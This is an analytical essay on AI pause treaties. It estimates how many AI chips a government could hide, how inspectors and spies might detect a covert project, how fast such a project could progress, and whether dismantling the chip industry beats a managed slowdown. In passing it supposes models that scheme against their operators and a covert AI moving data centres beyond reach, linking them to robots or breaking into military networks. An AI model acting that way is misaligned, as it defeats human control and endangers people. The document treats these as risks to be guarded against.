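The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects assumes that China runs a competent project, which begins setting chips aside a year before the deal, and that the United States is equally competent at tracing them. Its median estimate is that China could keep roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. One of the scenario's authors thinks an American project could hide about as much, though the group has studied that case less closely.

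Half a per cent of the world's chips would be much easier for the United States to hide than for China. In the scenario, the United States has about 80 per cent of pre-deal compute and China about 8 per cent, so that amount is one in 160 American chips but one in 16 Chinese chips.

The group has published other figures that seem to conflict with the median. It expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and Astral Codex Ten treats the other 1.5 per cent as the most a cheating government could hide. That share is just above the top of the supplement's range, so it is close to a worst case. In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. A reader of the supplement found a median of 1.5 million. That would be 0.5 per cent of a stock of 300 million, which is a plausible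 size by 2030. One of the scenario's authors replied that the 1.5 million does not yet allow for detection.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Supplement's median, before detection | 1.5 million | about 0.5% |
| Existing chips that inspectors could not trace | 3 million of 200 million | 1.5% |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 290,000 to 1.6 million | about 2 to 11% |

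The last row is an outside check on the others. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which was about 14 per cent of world compute in the strike model, so the world had about 14 million. Smugglers had therefore moved roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI compute into China, about nine times the share in the supplement's median.

In one respect, smuggling chips was easier than hiding them under a deal would be. The smugglers were evading an American rule that China never accepted, and their customers could run the chips openly at home. Under a deal, American inspectors could enter Chinese data centres, and Chinese factories would have to account for their output. The smugglers also had about three years, while the supplement assumes one year of preparation. But a government that expected a deal and began earlier could presumably hide more.

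Investigators can document only a small part of chip smuggling. Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press reports and infers the rest. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At about $40,000 per H100, the price given in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, those shipments would amount to a few hundred chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reported a start-up founder's estimate that China had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024. It also found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers of complete servers who gave their stock had about 1,200 chips on average.

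### What inspectors could see

Inspectors could count every AI chip that leaves a factory and then check that each one is in a data centre, in a warehouse or recorded as scrapped. Under Plan A, buyers would have to register and would need permission to resell. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration already began requiring chipmakers in January 2026 to check who their customers are and how well those customers guard their chips.

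However, the buyer named in sales records may not be the real owner. The largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia brought in $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. Its ownership is so complex that C4ADS could say only that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

A count can also reveal a shortfall without proving a breach. If inspectors cannot trace 1.5 per cent of 200 million chips, three million are missing, mostly for innocent reasons such as poor records. A covert project's 500,000 chips would be only a sixth of that shortfall. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the power a large cluster uses. At the ratio of power to chips at xAI's Colossus 2, 500,000 H100-equivalents would use about 430 megawatts for the computers alone. The more efficient chips of 2029 would use less, but would still need a sizeable power supply.

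People are the other main source of evidence. In the RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. They warn that nobody has yet built or tested many of the devices. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines how one state could show another that it is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets.

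MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. An inspector who found 17 undeclared H100s in one building could establish a breach without showing what they were used for. All three works are mainly designs for inspection, so the smuggling record is still the best outside check on how many chips inspectors would miss.

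Inspectors' work gets harder as the stock of chips grows, as one of the scenario's authors acknowledges. To rule out 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents in a stock of 200 million, they have to account for 99.75 per cent of it. If the stock grows a hundredfold, they have to account for 99.9975 per cent. One reader quoted the plan's goal as 99.99 per cent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 per cent of compute. In the larger stock, the unverified 0.1 per cent would be 20 million H100-equivalents, 40 times the covert project's stock in the scenario. The true gap should be smaller, because new chips would go straight from an inspected factory to an inspected site, which makes them easier to track than old ones. Even so, if production is very large, diverting a tiny share of new chips could matter more than all the chips that went missing before the deal.

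### Ten years for one year's work

In the scenario, the pause takes full effect early in 2030, when an unrestrained race would be about a year from superintelligence. In the branch with a covert project, that project matches the best human experts in 2043 and reaches superintelligence in 2044. One reader could not understand why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when Plan A makes companies publish their algorithms.

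One of the scenario's authors said that the covert project has very little compute, which is a key driver of progress. In the scenario, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, about half of them used for AI research and development, while the covert project has 500,000. In a separate exchange, someone from the AI Futures Project's side estimated that the covert project had about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal.

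The exponents used earlier for research speed give a rough estimate of how fast a covert project would progress. If speed rises with compute to the power 0.7, a project with a thirtieth of the leader's compute needs 30^0.7, or about 11, years to do what the leader does in one. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents and larger hidden stocks, assuming that the thirtyfold gap applies to the project with a hidden stock of 500,000.

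| Hidden H100-equivalents | Leader's advantage | Years needed, exponent 0.7 | Square root | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 30 times | 11 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 million | 10 times | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 million | 5 times | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

A company in a race also learns from its rivals, so the project has to replace more than the leader's compute. All AI research together uses 200 times the project's compute, which changes the first row to 41 years with an exponent of 0.7, 14 with a square root and 5.8 with a cube root. The scenario's 14 years therefore looks reasonable with an exponent of 0.7, possible with a square root and much too long with a cube root. It also depends on the project having 500,000 H100-equivalents. With the supplement's median of 1.5 million, an 11-year estimate would fall to five years.

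The link between this result and the compute overhang is somewhat reassuring for supporters of Plan A. A high exponent makes an overhang more dangerous, because a race with ten thousand times the compute finishes in hours, but it also greatly slows a small covert project. A low exponent makes an overhang less dangerous but slows the covert project less. It is therefore inconsistent to claim both that an overhang would produce an explosion within a day and that 500,000 hidden chips would be nearly as good as 15 million.

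A separate check uses only the amount of computation that training and experiments require. One reader took from *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, a figure of 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP for creating its superintelligent system, Agent-5. With chips running at 30 per cent of capacity, 500,000 H100s would need about eight and a half years, and 1.5 million would need a little under three. This is a weak check because the figures come from a fictional scenario, and better algorithms would shorten the times.

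The reply also depends on when governments sign. The 11 years would shrink to less than three if the race was three months from superintelligence at that point, and grow to 22 if it was two years away. One of the scenario's authors says that a deal made about a year before AI can take over a company's coding "looks very good" in this respect, that an earlier deal looks better, and that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal comes later.

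### What leaks to the project

The reader's point about published algorithms needs its own answer. The project can use whatever the rest of the world finds out, and how much that is depends on how secretive the lawful companies are. One of the scenario's authors compares three arrangements:

- Under total research transparency, which Plan A adopts, companies publish their training code and algorithms but keep finished models and some data secret.
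- Under filtered transparency, a chosen group of auditors and researchers works for long periods in sealed-off facilities and sends out only the safety information that governments have agreed to share.
- Under algorithmic security, the people inside the sealed-off facilities send out almost nothing, perhaps a periodic yes or no.

The estimate assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A rival can steal the second half only by stealing model weights, so

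share of progress that leaks = ½ × (share of algorithms and data that leaks) + ½ × (share of model weights that leaks)

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress that leaks | Safety information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

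The original table labels its first column of figures as the share that companies defend, but the totals add up only if the column shows the share that leaks. Some algorithms do not leak even under total transparency, because they work only at large scale or with particular hardware.

How much time the leaks save can be worked out roughly. Suppose that the project would need 10.8 years alone and that the lawful world covers the same ground at an even pace over ten years. If a share λ of the lawful world's progress reaches the project and adds to its own, then

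years needed = 1 / (1/10.8 + λ/10)

The next table also gives the result if the project cannot replace its chips and they fail at Meta's rate of 9 per cent a year.

| Arrangement | Years needed, chips last | Years needed, chips fail |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 8 | 9 |
| Filtered transparency | 9 | 11 |
| Algorithmic security | 10 | 15 |
| Nothing leaks | 11 | 19 |

Leaks matter most to a project whose chips are wearing out, because its own research slows every year while published work keeps arriving. By this estimate, Plan A's openness shortens the period of safety from a covert project by two to six years, compared with the most secretive arrangement. The author accepts this loss because openness would let regulators, academics and rival companies check one another's work. The estimate probably slightly overstates the loss, since some of what leaks would duplicate what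 the project had already found.

Averages understate the danger of stolen weights, because a thief gets a whole model or nothing. "10 per cent" may be better understood as a one-in-ten chance that the project obtains everything the leader has. In the scenario, lawful companies reach the level of the best human experts around 2035. The covert project gets there in 2043 and reaches superintelligence a year later. If it stole an expert-level model in 2035, it might reach superintelligence around 2036 instead of 2044. With its own copy, it would also avoid a problem raised by someone from the AI Futures Project's side, that monitoring would stop it from quietly using the lawful models for its research.

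Plan A relies on physical protection against model theft. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people entering and leaving. The figure of more than a decade for a covert project therefore holds only if this protection works at every site in every country that stores an expert-level model.

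### Keeping the secret

The Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest known case of cheating on an arms treaty, shows that a state can keep a secret for years even when many people share it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian medicine. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and nobody outside the country could prove otherwise.

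The first senior witness from the programme came forward ten years later, in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described what it did. When American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin finally admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

An AI agreement should do better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. A bioweapons plant also looks much like a vaccine plant, whereas a large AI cluster needs conspicuous amounts of electricity. But the AI Futures Project's estimate leaves room for ambiguous evidence like the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The treaty and the Soviet weapons programme both continued after the leak, although the Americans strongly suspected a violation.

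The Soviet case also suggests that governments might cheat on a deal they want because they suspect the other side is cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991. A leader who fears superintelligence might still order a covert project in case the other side has one.

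The number of staff affects an AI project's secrecy more than its speed, because human labour has a small role beside compute in models of AI research. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (David Robert Grimes, 2016) estimates from three American scandals that each insider has about a four in a million chance per year of giving a secret away. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have a 4 per cent chance of exposure by an insider within ten years, and one with 10,000 would have a 33 per cent chance. The same formula gives about 80 per cent for the Soviet biological weapons programme, with 30,000 people over the 14 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only three scandals, and people in a closed state face much heavier punishment for talking. Even so, inspectors probably cannot count on whistleblowers alone to expose a small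 project.

Intelligence agencies can also detect covert projects, but it may take them years. Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar in about 2001, and American officials said they obtained convincing photographs of it only in 2007, shortly before Israel bombed it. The agencies needed about six years to identify a large industrial building in a closely watched region, though they did so before it started operating. At that speed, they would probably catch a covert AI project that needed ten years but might miss one that needed three.

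The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry is more optimistic. They put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent, and doubted that the United States or China would attempt one if both were afraid enough of AI to sign an agreement. The commenter also expected other governments to bomb a project they found, which may be too confident given how much a government could lose by attacking even a real covert project.

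### If a far better algorithm appears

These estimates assume that progress needs a lot of compute. One reader of the plan doubted this, using the human brain as a comparison. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about what one H100 provides, is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. The reader imagined a covert project that simulates a brain at 100 times normal speed, gives it 25 years of experience in three months, and then trains 10,000 copies in different specialities.

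The first step would take only about 100 H100s. The second would take about a million, which is fewer than the supplement's median but twice as many as the covert project has in the scenario. If somebody found such an algorithm, an agreement that located 99.9 per cent of all chips would not stop a covert project. Groups other than governments could also use the algorithm. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, expects that once such an approach is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

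Someone replying from the AI Futures Project's side thought this unlikely, because sudden changes in design that work on far less compute than the leaders use have been rare. People have also thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and it isn't obvious that a pause would increase the effort. This argument is fair for any one year but weaker over a long pause, because even a 1 per cent chance each year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade and 26 per cent over thirty years. A ban on large training runs might also lead more researchers to look for methods that don't need them.

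Steady improvement could eventually have a similar effect, but ordinary computers cannot currently replace AI chips. Astral Codex Ten gives Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which no government could arrange in secret. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

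Under the plan, governments would limit production of consumer hardware, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, if production looked likely to reach about twice its current level. On present trends, that would happen in the mid-2030s. But this trigger depends on the number of computers, and better algorithms reduce the number a project needs. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a project that had needed 5 to 10 per cent of consumer computers would need only 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, even if the total number had not grown. A safer trigger would be based on effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware.

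### The chance that a covert project overtakes the deal

One of the scenario's authors estimates that, under Plan A, there is about a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the lawful one or comes close enough to force the other governments to speed up. Another estimate from the AI Futures Project's side gives about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project matches the best human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. The two estimates are compatible because the first also includes projects that other governments discover too late. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

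If the commenter's 70 per cent chance of discovery applies to a period of ten years, the chance is about 11 per cent a year. A project that needs nine years, as in the table for total transparency with failing chips, then has a 34 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one that needs five years has a 55 per cent chance. If there is an even chance that a government starts a covert project, the risk that it finishes unnoticed is about 17 per cent for a nine-year project and 27 per cent for a five-year one, a range that includes the author's figure of 20 per cent. If the chance that anyone tries is only 20 per cent, the risk falls to between 7 and 11 per cent.

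The author says elsewhere that the chance of a serious attempt may be low. This is hard to reconcile with the 20 per cent figure unless most of the remaining risk comes from projects that governments find but fail to stop. The author still considers a breakdown of the deal the larger danger, with a probability of about 50 per cent within ten years, and rates its outcomes as only about 1.3 times better than those of a successful covert project.

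The risk from covert projects should also change as the agreement ages. In the scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because AI has given them reliable lie detectors and ways to check data centres without exposing secrets. Kokotajlo thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely in a world that pauses at expert-level AI. Without them, inspectors in 2040 would rely on much the same methods as in 2030, and a project that began with the deal would have been running for ten years.

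## Long pauses against the risk of a covert lead

Every extra year of a pause gives a covert project another year to work. Dismantling the chip industry would lengthen the pause, but it would also remove the lawful AI companies that a covert project would otherwise have to outdo. In July 2026 the commenter who proposed dismantling the industry argued about this with defenders of the scenario in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Both sides relied mostly on judgement, but the figures in earlier sections are enough to test most of their claims.

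### The exchange over hidden chips

The commenter argued that an agreement would collapse slowly after dismantling, and that governments could revive it during the 10 to 20 years of rebuilding. The construction records support a rebuilding time that long only if the treaty also covers older immersion lithography machines, the engineers stay scattered and almost no chips survive.

The person who replied accepted that governments willing to adopt Plan A might also be willing to dismantle the industry, and that this could turn out better. But they worried about a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips. Under Plan A the project would gain little, because lawful companies would have vastly more chips, but it might win if the industry had been dismantled. They imagined a 2040 in which the economy has recovered but governments still cannot agree on how to restart AI safely. By then the covert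 project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, with superintelligence likely a few years after that. The person was unsure, and thought the group's model of covert projects might support either approach.

The same number of hidden chips is a very different share of the world's compute in each design. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes the scenario's 2032 cap on American compute, 5 billion H100-equivalents. The table compares hidden stocks, including the 500,000 that the scenario gives its covert project, with the lawful stock.

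| Design | Lawful stock (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 hidden | 500,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A in 2032, United States alone | 5 billion | 1 for every 50,000 | 1 for every 10,000 |
| Shutdown, chips left in place | 200 million | 1 for every 2,000 | 1 for every 400 |
| Dismantling, 1% kept under guard | 2 million | 1 for every 20 | 1 for every 4 |
| Complete dismantling | none | no lawful rival | no lawful rival |

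The share matters because it limits how governments can respond. Under Plan A they could answer a covert lead with thousands of times as much compute. After a shutdown they would need about a year to restart, and after complete dismantling they would have nothing to switch on. But Plan A has a weakness, because a defector could use the lawful chips as well as hidden ones, as in the one-week breakout that Forethought fears.

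How soon a covert project finishes depends on how many chips it has, regardless of their share of the total. On the earlier assumptions, a leading company one year from superintelligence had about 150 times the compute of 100,000 hidden chips. The next table shows how long the covert project would take to do that year's work with no outside research to copy. In the last column, the commenter's five-year chip life means that half of the chips fail every five years.

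| How research speed rises with compute | Chips last | 9% fail each year | Half fail every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.7 | 33 years | never | never |
| Square root | 12 years | 18 years | 27 years |
| Cube root | 5 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The reply's picture of 2040 fits if progress scales with the square root of compute and the chips last. It does not fit an exponent of 0.7, which matches the scenario's estimate of how compute speeds up an intelligence explosion. At that exponent, a project would need about 500,000 chips to finish in 11 years. So the worry is reasonable, but for a larger project than the reply describes. Chip wear helps the commenter's case a great deal if progress depends heavily on compute, but hardly at all if it depends on it only weakly. A project could also keep spare chips in storage, where they would probably age slowly.

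Dismantling also leaves a covert project less to copy, which neither side mentioned. With 100,000 lasting chips and an exponent of 0.7, the project would get about 30 per cent of the way in ten years on its own. Under Plan A's research transparency, published methods would take it about two-thirds of the way.

The reply also relied on the chance that spies would find a covert project, which the commenter put at 70 per cent. If that figure covers ten years, a 12-year project has about a one in four chance of finishing unnoticed, and an 18-year project about one in nine.

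If the world dismantled its large AI clusters, inspection would be simpler in one respect, because any large cluster would be a breach and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was computing. But 100,000 chips would become valuable to countries that could never compete under Plan A, so inspectors would have more governments to watch. Smugglers have already moved at least 290,000 H100-equivalents into China, so a determined state that started early could plausibly collect 100,000.

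According to the rejoinder, a covert AI under Plan A could devise a way to move a few per cent of the lawful clusters out of reach of bombs and connect them to an existing robot economy. Three per cent of the American cap in 2032 would be 150 million H100-equivalents, 300 times the covert stock in the scenario, and the same cap allows 80 million robots. After dismantling, by contrast, the covert AI's owners would have to build robots, factories and chips almost from nothing, where satellites could see them.

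This argument depends on there being few robots, which a pause might not ensure. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) predicts that a pause would barely slow robotics, because AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for it and the remaining engineering is fairly ordinary. If a shutdown left the chips in place, the number of robots would keep growing. Dismantling would limit them only if it removed the chips that control them. A covert superintelligence might not need robots anyway, if it could break into military networks or design a pathogen. The commenter conceded that an AI able to build an army in a basement would defeat the argument.

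### Breakdown and covert overtaking together

One of the scenario's authors estimates the ten-year risks at about 50 per cent for breakdown and 20 per cent for covert overtaking. Suppose that the two risks are independent and stay constant from year to year. With h for the breakdown rate and c for the rate of covert overtaking,

chance that neither has happened after t years = exp(−(h + c) × t)

With the estimated values h = 0.069 and c = 0.022, the chance that neither event has happened is 40 per cent after ten years, 16 per cent after twenty and 6 per cent after thirty. Breakdown comes first in about three cases out of four.

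Both assumptions are rough. A covert project is very unlikely to overtake anyone in its first few years, so the constant rate overstates the early risk. The two risks also affect each other, since discovering a covert project could end the deal, and a government that expects the deal to end has more reason to start a covert project.

Suppose that dismantling halves the rate of breakdown and doubles the rate of covert overtaking. Breakdown might become less likely because a quick breakout would no longer be worthwhile, and covert overtaking more likely because a covert project would have no lawful rivals. The effects could be reversed if the industry fought the treaty hard enough and the commenter is right about spies. Nobody has measured either effect, so the table is only an illustration.

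| Chance that neither has happened | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's estimates | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Breakdown rate halved, covert rate doubled | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Breakdown rate doubled, covert rate halved | 22% | 5% | 1% |

Breakdown is the larger risk, so halving it lowers the total risk even if the covert risk doubles. The covert rate would have to rise about two and a half times to cancel the reduction.

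The table counts both failures as equally final, which is wrong for dismantling. A breakdown then leaves years of rebuilding, whereas a covert project that reaches superintelligence ends the pause immediately. With R for the restart time and no new agreements, the mean time until somebody builds superintelligence is

mean time = 1/(h + c) + [h/(h + c)] × [1 − exp(−cR)]/c

The term 1/(h + c) is the average time until the first of the two failures. The rest of the formula adds the time needed to restart after a breakdown, allowing for the chance that the covert project finishes first. The next table assumes that restarting takes one year after a shutdown and 14 years after dismantling.

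| Case | Mean time to superintelligence | Covert project gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, author's risks | 12 years | 26% |
| Dismantling, same risks | 20 years | 45% |
| Dismantling, breakdown halved, covert doubled | 17 years | 77% |
| Dismantling, both halved | 32 years | 35% |

Dismantling gains time in every row, but it also raises the chance that a covert project wins the race. This is true even if the covert rate stays the same, because the project has longer to finish. The last row is closest to the commenter's own view, and its extra twenty years depend on both guesses being right.

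The commenter hoped for a pause of about a century. New agreements could repair breakdowns, but they could not undo a covert victory. At the author's rate, the chance of going 100 years without a covert victory is 11 per cent. If the rate halved every decade, the chance would be 64 per cent. One participant in the discussion gave reasons to expect such a decline. Hiding chips would become more shameful, new officials would learn the secret and might reveal it, owners would wear the chips out or sell them to a buy-back scheme, and intelligence agencies would go on collecting clues. Better algorithms would raise the risk, though, because the same hidden chips could do more each year.

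### What the added years are worth

The same author estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown along Plan A's lines, 50 per cent after a crude one that only caps compute, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. By these estimates, the delay itself adds 30 percentage points and running it well adds another 45.

Kokotajlo is less optimistic, seeing roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours. The 95 per cent figure applies only if everything goes according to the scenario, so it leaves out the ways the plan could fail.

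The calculation can also include breakdown and covert projects. If Plan A has a 40 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and any failure leaves a 20 per cent chance of a great future, the overall chance of a great future is 50 per cent. If the built-up compute makes failure worse, so that only 10 per cent of failures turn out well, the overall chance falls to 44 per cent. *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that the speed of a resumed race is the main source of danger, since researchers would have learned more about controlling AI by then. If 30 per cent of failures turn out well for that reason, the overall chance is 56 per cent.

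A thorough dismantling would give the world about ten years even if the treaty collapsed at once, so only a covert project could shorten that time. Treating those years as a crude slowdown gives a 44 per cent chance of a great future at the author's covert rate. Doubling that rate lowers the chance to 39 per cent, and halving it raises the chance to 47 per cent. These figures are so close to Plan A's that small changes in the estimates would reverse the ranking of the two plans. The figures for dismantling are probably slightly too high, because after an early collapse engineers could reassemble and rebuild in less than ten years.

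The comparison therefore depends on whether governments would run Plan A well. The commenter doubted they would and invented a story to show why. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model subtly smarter. The American agency responsible for responding has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that it may make models more inclined to scheme against their operators. The agency takes another month to call a busy president, who then has to threaten war over a technical score. The commenter admitted that capable AI assistants might help the agency more than the story allows. But if the story is even half right, Plan A's decade would be worth between 50 and 95 per cent.

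The value of a year of pause also depends on who does the safety research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans worked on it, while a billion trustworthy human-level AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might solve the problem in a few years. A world that had dismantled its compute would have no such AIs. One participant in the discussion took the opposite view, arguing that the few researchers whose approach has any hope hardly need compute and won't for decades, so the less compute the world has, the better.

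Other uses of the time would take much longer to pay off. Some people in the discussion wanted to use a long pause to raise human intelligence through genetic engineering. One of them thought selecting or editing embryos was quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up. Someone from the scenario's side thought a large rise across a whole population would need at least 40 years even if everything went quickly, and doubted that smarter people would be more careful, since many very intelligent people already work at the companies racing to build superintelligence. At the author's covert rate, a pause has a 41 per cent chance of lasting 40 years without a covert project overtaking it, even if governments repair every breakdown.

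The commenter wanted a century-long pause mainly because they thought the world tends to improve, as Europe has since 1926. Relations between France and Germany were improving in 1926, and Germany joined the League of Nations that year, but the two countries were at war thirteen years later. The pause would have to survive a period like that, or someone would have to revive it afterwards.

A long pause does not have to be perfect to be worth having, but it can be too long. Suppose that every ten years of crude slowdown removes the same share of the remaining danger. The author's estimates imply that the chance of a bad outcome falls from 80 to 50 per cent in the first decade, which is a factor of 0.625. At that pace it would take 59 years of crude slowdown to match ten years of the well-run kind. Meanwhile a covert project might win, which returns the chance to 20 per cent. The chance of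 a great future after a pause of T years is then

0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−cT) × (1 − 0.625^(T/10))

The formula assumes that governments repair every breakdown and can restart AI development whenever they choose. It has a maximum because waiting eventually increases the risk from covert projects by more than it reduces the risk from the AI itself.

| Chance of covert overtaking in ten years | Best length of pause | Chance of a great future |
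|---|---|---|
| 11% (rate halved) | 35 years | 64% |
| 20% (author's estimate) | 24 years | 52% |
| 36% (rate doubled) | 15 years | 41% |

On these assumptions, a crude pause should last decades rather than a century. Dismantling makes it hard to end the pause at the right time, because getting advanced AI back in year 24 would require starting to rebuild in about year 10.

In the same discussion, one participant proposed leaving research free and heavily restricting the supply of compute. They thought that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years, which happens to match the best pause lengths. *Additional research for Plan A* considers a similar version, which limits AI through compute instead of algorithms, and calls it more enforceable than Plan A. Researchers could still study capable systems, and there would be no large stock of new chips available for a race.

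The claim that a pause could last 15 to 30 years came without a calculation, and it requires severe cuts in compute. If superintelligence is a year away and research speed rises with compute to the power 0.7, stretching that year to 15 or 30 means cutting compute by a factor of about 48 or 130. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the factors are 225 and 900. If the limits start when superintelligence is three years away, cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 27 is enough at 0.7, and 25 to 100 with the square root. A pause that long is therefore plausible only if governments act early or remove most of the chips, which would already be a partial dismantling. Unrestricted research would also give covert projects every new method.

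### What dismantling would cost the economy

The commenter expected dismantling to cause a huge stock-market crash but doubted that it would be more than twice as bad as the crash under Plan A, which would also stop growth that investors had already paid for. Someone objected that delaying explosive growth for 100 years must be more than twice as bad as delaying it for ten. With ρ for the discount rate, a delay of T years destroys this share of the value of future growth:

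1 − exp(−ρT)

At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a ten-year delay destroys 18 per cent of the value and a century's delay destroys 86 per cent, nearly five times as much. At 7 per cent, the losses are 50 and almost 100 per cent, so the commenter's factor of two is about right. Bayesian Investor predicts interest rates of roughly 7 per cent in 2029 with a pause and 11 per cent without any regulation of AI. Those rates presumably include inflation, and at 4.5 per cent a century's delay destroys 2.7 times as much as a ten-year one. The objection is therefore strong at today's low rates and weaker if investors come to believe in explosive growth. The objector also pointed out that Plan A allows a lot of growth during its ten years.

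The commenter then conceded part of the point and estimated that Plan A's initial crash would be 30 to 50 per cent as large as the one from dismantling, because Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown and investors could not be sure that governments would lift it. The objector thought 30 per cent might be about double the right figure, since investors would also see a good chance that progress would soon resume.

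In May 2026 Bayesian Investor estimated how far a pause would lower share prices, partly to judge how strong the political opposition would be. The median estimate was a fall of 27.8 per cent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and of 34 to 69 per cent in the parts of the market closest to AI. The same blogger later wrote, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, that the pause in this analysis was broadly similar to Plan A. If the commenter's 30 to 50 per cent is right, dismantling would cut the index by 56 to 93 per cent. The low end is about as bad as the fall between 2007 and 2009, and the high end is worse than the fall that began in 1929, so at least one of the two estimates is probably too pessimistic.

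A market crash is also a poor measure of the harm. A commenter on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* thought the analysis confused the stock market with the economy, because money that leaves one industry moves to the next best one. This is fair for a shutdown, but dismantling would also destroy working equipment. Computing hardware currently costs about $26,000 per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt and the size of Colossus 2. Replacing the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would therefore cost about $360 billion. Replacing the 200 million projected in the scenario by 2029 would cost $5 trillion at the same price, or less if chips get cheaper. Governments that wanted to compensate the owners would save a great deal by acting early.

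The growth that dismantling gives up could be far larger. *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that American output in the scenario grows by a little over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039. Seven years of that would make the economy about 61 times as large. The reviewer thinks growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year is more likely, which would make it 6 to 27 times as large, compared with 1.2 times at an ordinary rate of 3 per cent. These forecasts depend on far more electricity and much more efficient chips. Five billion H100s would draw 3.5 terawatts, about as much as all the world's power stations now produce on average.

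*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* opposes a pause because of this growth. It argues that if AI that can replace human labour raises growth tenfold or more, stopping AI would be like stopping nearly all technological progress, and pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. The argument works only if the growth comes without the catastrophe that supporters of a pause expect.

The loss of growth would also affect whether a pause survives. In the scenario, Americans each receive a $45,000 dividend in 2032, which the reviewer thinks would reduce the political risks to the deal. Plan S would have no such dividend, so the reviewer expects it to be less stable. But the economy would still grow if a shutdown left the chips running existing models. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that freezing AI at its present ability would still change the economy about as much as the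 internet did, over 20 years. Dismantling the chips would give up most of that too, because today's models need them.

The harm that dismantling would do to people who never use AI depends on which chip factories it closes. A treaty that destroyed only the newest lithography machines would leave older plants making decent processors for phones and laptops, but the restart would take a few years at most. If the treaty reached back to 28-nanometre plants, the restart would take much longer, and new phones would have processors like those of about 2010. The participant who proposed the widest ban noted that it would not affect data storage or fibre-optic networks, so the world would keep some of its gains since then. The ban would still be much harder politically than one on AI alone, because it would affect every new computer.
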